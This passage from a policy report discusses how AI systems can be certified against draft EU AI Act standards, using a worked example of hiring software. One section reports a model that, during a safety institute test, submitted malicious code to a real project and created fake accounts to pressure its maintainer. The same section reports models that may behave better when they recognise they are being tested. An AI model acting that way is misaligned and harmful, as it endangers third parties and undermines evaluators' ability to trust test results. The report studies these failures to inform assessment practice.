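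For example, a company that makes software for finding lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could allow the company to release the new version only if it found at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a set of scans that the developers had never used. The FDA would have reviewed that minimum before the company retrained the software.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft suggests nearly the same documentation as the FDA: a description of the changes, a step-by-step procedure with test limits, and an impact assessment. It also says the provider can assess the combined effect of all the planned changes, which is useful because updates that are harmless individually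 may be harmful together.

This is good evidence that the device precedent can work for systems that are updated, but the approach works best when the developer knows what will change. A hiring company that rents its language model from another firm may not know what the next version will do. It could instead set a test in advance and promise to use a new model only if it passes. The Act's exemption for planned changes covers systems that keep learning, so this company would have to rely on the general definition and argue that it had "foreseen or planned" the replacement.

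The precedent also depends on an outside reviewer. FDA staff examine a manufacturer's plan, while a provider of hiring software approves its own. The provider could voluntarily have an independent assessor review the plan and list on the certificate which changes would keep the certificate valid. The buyer would then know, for example, that a new prompt had to pass an agreed test and that adding a new tool would invalidate the certificate.

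### When test results stop predicting behaviour

A certificate is useful only if a product behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

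The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when a situation looks like a test. A model's remark about being tested does not show that the belief changed its behaviour. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall.

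An assessor can report how often a model said it was being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. If a model refused every harmful request but called half of them artificial, a buyer should trust the result less than if it had made no such remarks. Their absence is only mildly reassuring, since a model might recognise a test without saying so.

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had programmed this deception, so investigators could look for the code responsible. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which would leave an inspector with much less to look for.

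Tests can also stop being useful. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI models fix problems taken from real software projects. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which can inflate their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which can lower them. A certificate could therefore quote a model's score accurately and still give a buyer little information about the model's ability.

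The pull test for a medical tube connector remains useful however often it is repeated, because the connector cannot learn from earlier tests. To keep an AI system from learning the test, an assessor can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. This makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce the results or compare them from year to year, which are two of the main benefits of a published standard. The assessor could publish retired questions so that others could at least check past work.

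Another option is to test the system where people will use it. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft defines such "real-world conditions testing". Under that draft, it can require the participation and informed consent of the people involved. In hiring, an applicant could lose a job because of a bad ranking. A safer first step is to run the software alongside human recruiters without showing them its ranking, then compare its results with theirs. This shows only how the tested version performed with those applicants, so the certificate still needs to state the version and an expiry date.

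### Four statements about one recruitment system

Suppose that in December 2026 a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A bank wants to buy it and asks for proof that the company's risk management meets prEN 18228. The company hires an unaccredited evaluation provider.

Under the company's own rule, the software must shortlist women at no less than 85 per cent of the rate for men. The assessor runs it on 4,000 past applications, half from women and half from men. It shortlists 440 women (22 per cent) and 500 men (25 per cent). The women's rate is 88 per cent of the men's, so the software passes.

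The marketing department suggests saying "Certified to EN 18228." This claim is false because no such European Standard exists yet. It also goes against the warning on the draft's cover.

Buyers could easily mistake the draft, prEN 18228, for a standard they can already be certified against. VDE calls it "the newly developed EN 18228", without the "pr" that marks a draft. The draft's shop page on iTeh Standards has a "Get Certified" box that offers to connect buyers with accredited certification bodies "for this standard", but European accreditation bodies do not accredit certifiers to certify against drafts. The box contains sponsored listings, and the same page marks the draft "Not Harmonized".

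The company then offers to add the missing "pr", so that the statement reads "Certified to prEN 18228." The standard's name is now correct, and the European accreditation rule does not stop an unaccredited assessor from using these words. But the statement omits the edition, the date, the product and the assessor's status. "Certified" also suggests that an authority has accepted the requirements, which has not happened.

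A more careful version, "Conforms to the May 2026 draft of EN 18228", identifies the edition and makes clear that it is a draft. However, CEN-CENELEC's text relies on prEN 18229-1, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, without specifying an edition. To support a claim of full conformity, the assessor must name the version of prEN 18229-1 it used and check the relevant parts. The statement also omits the company's 85 per cent rule, which another company could have set at 95 per cent.

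By December, the committee could also have begun to revise the clauses the assessor relied on. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records a 12-week ballot on the draft that began on 7 May, and DIN collected comments in Germany from 11 September to 11 November.

The fullest version takes a paragraph:

> Between 1 and 16 December 2026, [assessor] assessed the company's risk management for its ranking software, version 4.2, against clauses 4 to 11 of prEN 18228:2026, the May 2026 enquiry draft. The company met the requirements in those clauses under its own risk criteria, which are attached with the test results. The assessment excluded clause 12, on activities before and after sale, and all requirements from prEN 18229-1. The assessment is not accredited and gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. It covers only the attached model, prompt and tools, and expires when EN 18228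 is published or on 30 June 2027, whichever comes first.

If the attachments are complete, the bank can check each part of this statement. It can also buy the draft from DIN, at prices from €173.40. The excluded clause 12 covers collecting and acting on information about the system, so the bank would need other evidence that the company will notice if the rankings get worse.

The sentence about presumption of conformity is useful for a draft, because even a standards body can claim the presumption too early. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) said on 23 July that EN 18286 provided the presumption, nearly three months before the standard's citation in the Official Journal took effect.

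The attached results also need a margin of error. For samples of this size, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 98 per cent for the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's. The measured ratio of 88 per cent passes, but the true ratio could be below the company's limit of 85 per cent. If the two rates stayed the same, the assessor would need about 42,000 applications to put the whole interval above that limit. The statement "The company met the requirements" is therefore more certain than the test justifies, unless the company's rule refers only to the measured ratio.

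### Where the six views disagree

All six views reject "Certified to EN 18228". They differ over what to do with the other statements.

| View | "Certified to prEN 18228" | "Conforms to the May 2026 draft" | The full paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify only to published standards | Reject | Reject as a basis for accreditation | Permit as an unaccredited report |
| Use a draft if the claim names it | Add the edition and date | Accept if the assessor also covers prEN 18229-1 | Accept |
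| Use unrecognised standards as evidence | Reject | Ask for the data instead | Accept if the bank can judge the data |
| Judge by the law and the state of the art | Not enough | Treat as one sign of good practice | Add a comparison with Article 9 of the Act |
| Publish private criteria | Name a private scheme instead | Turn the chosen clauses into published criteria | Issue a certificate to those criteria |
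| Report findings only | Reject | Remove the verdict | Keep the results and remove "met the requirements" |

The disagreement about the verdict matters most in practice here. People who favour named drafts would keep "met the requirements", because that is what the assessor concluded. Those who favour findings alone would instead give the bank the 88 per cent, the confidence interval and the company's limit. The second group has the stronger argument in this case, since the result is too close to the limit for a simple pass to be informative. If the ratio had been 99 per cent in a much larger sample, the verdict would have left out little.

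The views also differ on when the certificate should expire. A private scheme's criteria would not lapse when EN 18228 appeared, so the scheme's owner could let the certificate run for its normal term. An assessor who judges by the state of the art might want the certificate to end sooner if better tests for bias became available. Findings remain a record of version 4.2, but they no longer describe the product once the company replaces the model, which could happen well before the committee publishes the standard.
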